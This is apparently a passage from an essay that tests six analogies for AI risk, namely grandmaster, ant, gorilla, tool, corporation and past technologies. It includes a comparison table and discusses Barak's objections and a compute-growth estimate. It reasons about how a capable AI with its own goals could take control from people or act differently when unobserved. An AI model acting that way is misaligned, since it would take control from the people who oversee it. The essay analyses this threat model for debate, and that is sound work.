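The speaker should also state whether the claim is that something could happen or that it probably will. One real case can show that a kind of event is possible, but showing that it is likely takes a base rate or a mechanism. One of Barnett's readers argued on these grounds that comparing AI alignment to steering a rocket shouldn't convince anyone that we are doomed, but can lead researchers to ask whether engineers' assumptions about steering also hold for AI. But a possibility can be worth acting on even if it isn't likely, as when a family buys a smoke alarm without expecting a fire.

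A final test is to ask what observation would make the speaker drop the comparison. Barak jokes that the shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is the perfect metaphor for AI because nobody knows what a shoggoth is, so everyone can agree. His own favourite comparison, between deep learning and human learning, suggests a prediction that could fail, which is that models should learn much better if they start with easy material, as children do. When he wrote, he had not seen a convincing demonstration of this. He kept the comparison but stopped relying on it for that prediction, which is reasonable, since one failure may only show that the two kinds of learning differ in that respect. This test is less useful for claims about superhuman AI, because the observation that would settle the matter might come too late to help.

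### The tests applied to the six comparisons

The last column of this table covers the distinction between what could happen and what probably will.

| Comparison | What is left without it | A rival source | Feature AI must share | A reason to drop it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | Evidence about AI's skill and resources | A grandmaster without a queen | Skill that outweighs a poor start | Capable AI keeps losing realistic contests to better-equipped people | We can sometimes foresee who will win without foreseeing how |
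| Ant | Most goals are easier to reach with more resources | Bees, which people keep alive for honey | Indifference, and a use for what we need | AI reliably gives up gains to spare people, even when unobserved | AI could destroy us without hating us |
| Gorilla | A list of abilities that lead to control | Physicists who work for politicians | The abilities that gave humans control | AI far exceeds us in those abilities and people still control it | A more capable party can end up deciding our fate |
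| Tool | Developers can make a person approve each action | A guard dog | A person decides whether to act | Owners let AI act alone, as many now do | Capable AI can work as an adviser, and owners can answer for it |
| Corporation | Experiments on teams of AI agents | Governments, some of which have killed millions | Dependence on people who can refuse | Firms run well without human staff | A system can pursue aims that its parts don't share |
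| Past technologies | Data on how companies use AI | The atomic bomb | People have to do the adapting | Heavy users of AI reorganise far faster than companies did with computers | Most businesses will probably change slowly while people do the adapting |

The gorilla analogy is hard to judge because the result depends on what we replace the gorillas with. If we use dogs, the weaker party lives much better, but humans are still in charge. So the swap changes any conclusion about how AI would treat us, but not the conclusion about control. Physicists who take orders from politicians are a bigger problem for the analogy. The gap in ability is small, as with Fermi and Turing, but physicists also work inside institutions that other people built and pay for, as AI does and gorillas never did. The gorilla analogy therefore shows that losing control is possible, and the rest of the argument has to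 come from AI's actual abilities.

Barak has another objection to treating AI as a new species. He is sure that some AI will eventually be like an individual creature with its own goals, but he doubts that most strong AIs will be. The gorilla argument could still hold, because one such AI might be enough to cause a disaster. But its proponents would then have to explain why people, helped by all the other AIs, could not stop that AI.

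Barak also offers a rough calculation to use instead of the species comparison. He assumes that AI improves mainly through computing power, and that computing power grows tenfold about every seven years, the pace of Moore's law. If matching people at the hardest skill takes 1,000 times as much computing power as matching them at the easiest, AI would be better than people at some things and worse at others for about 21 years. AI companies have increased their computing power much faster than Moore's law by spending more, so 21 years is probably too long. But unlike the gorilla comparison, the calculation lets us see which assumption is wrong and put in a better number.

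Of the six analogies, only past technologies can support a claim about what is likely, because there are many records of how companies adopted new machines. The choice of technology still matters a great deal. Electricity took about 40 years to transform American factories, whereas the United States tested an atomic bomb seven years after scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. The bomb arrived faster because one government project could build it without waiting for thousands of businesses to reorganise. Electricity is therefore a better guide to when accountants will work differently than to how soon one determined laboratory could build something dangerous, for which the bomb is a closer match. As Hatz notes, critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology while AI has uses across the whole economy. That is a good reason not to copy nuclear treaties, but it doesn't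 affect how quickly a single project could move.

Whether the comparison to corporations holds depends on how broad it is. In 2023 Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi compared AI to markets, bureaucracies and democracies, which also turn huge amounts of information into something people can act on, such as a price or a decision. Farrell concluded that language models are nothing new. Barak replied that people use ChatGPT as a tutor and a coding assistant, jobs that no market or bureaucracy does. His reply refutes the claim that AI is nothing new, but not the narrower claim that societies can live with powerful systems nobody fully controls. That claim depends on whether the restraints on companies would also work on AI.

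### Where the six agree and where they differ

All six analogies are more useful for refuting a confident claim than for supporting a forecast of catastrophe or safety. The ant analogy refutes the idea that only a hostile AI could hurt us, and the corporation analogy refutes the idea that anything with bad goals and more ability than one person will destroy humanity. These conclusions are compatible, although people usually use the two analogies on opposite sides of the debate.

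In each comparison, it also matters a great deal whether the stronger party needs the weaker one. A beekeeper needs bees and a company needs workers, but a builder doesn't need ants.

The analogies differ on whether AI would have aims of its own. Comparing AI to a tool implies that it would not, whereas grandmasters, corporations and the builder in the ant analogy all have aims. Past technologies had none, so we can learn little from their history about what would happen if AI did.

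The analogies also differ in who made whom. Comparisons to tools, corporations and past technologies, all of which people made, are mostly reassuring, while comparisons to ants and gorillas, which had no part in designing humans, are mostly alarming. Chess programs don't fit this pattern. People built Stockfish and have no realistic chance of beating it, but they can close the program whenever they like.
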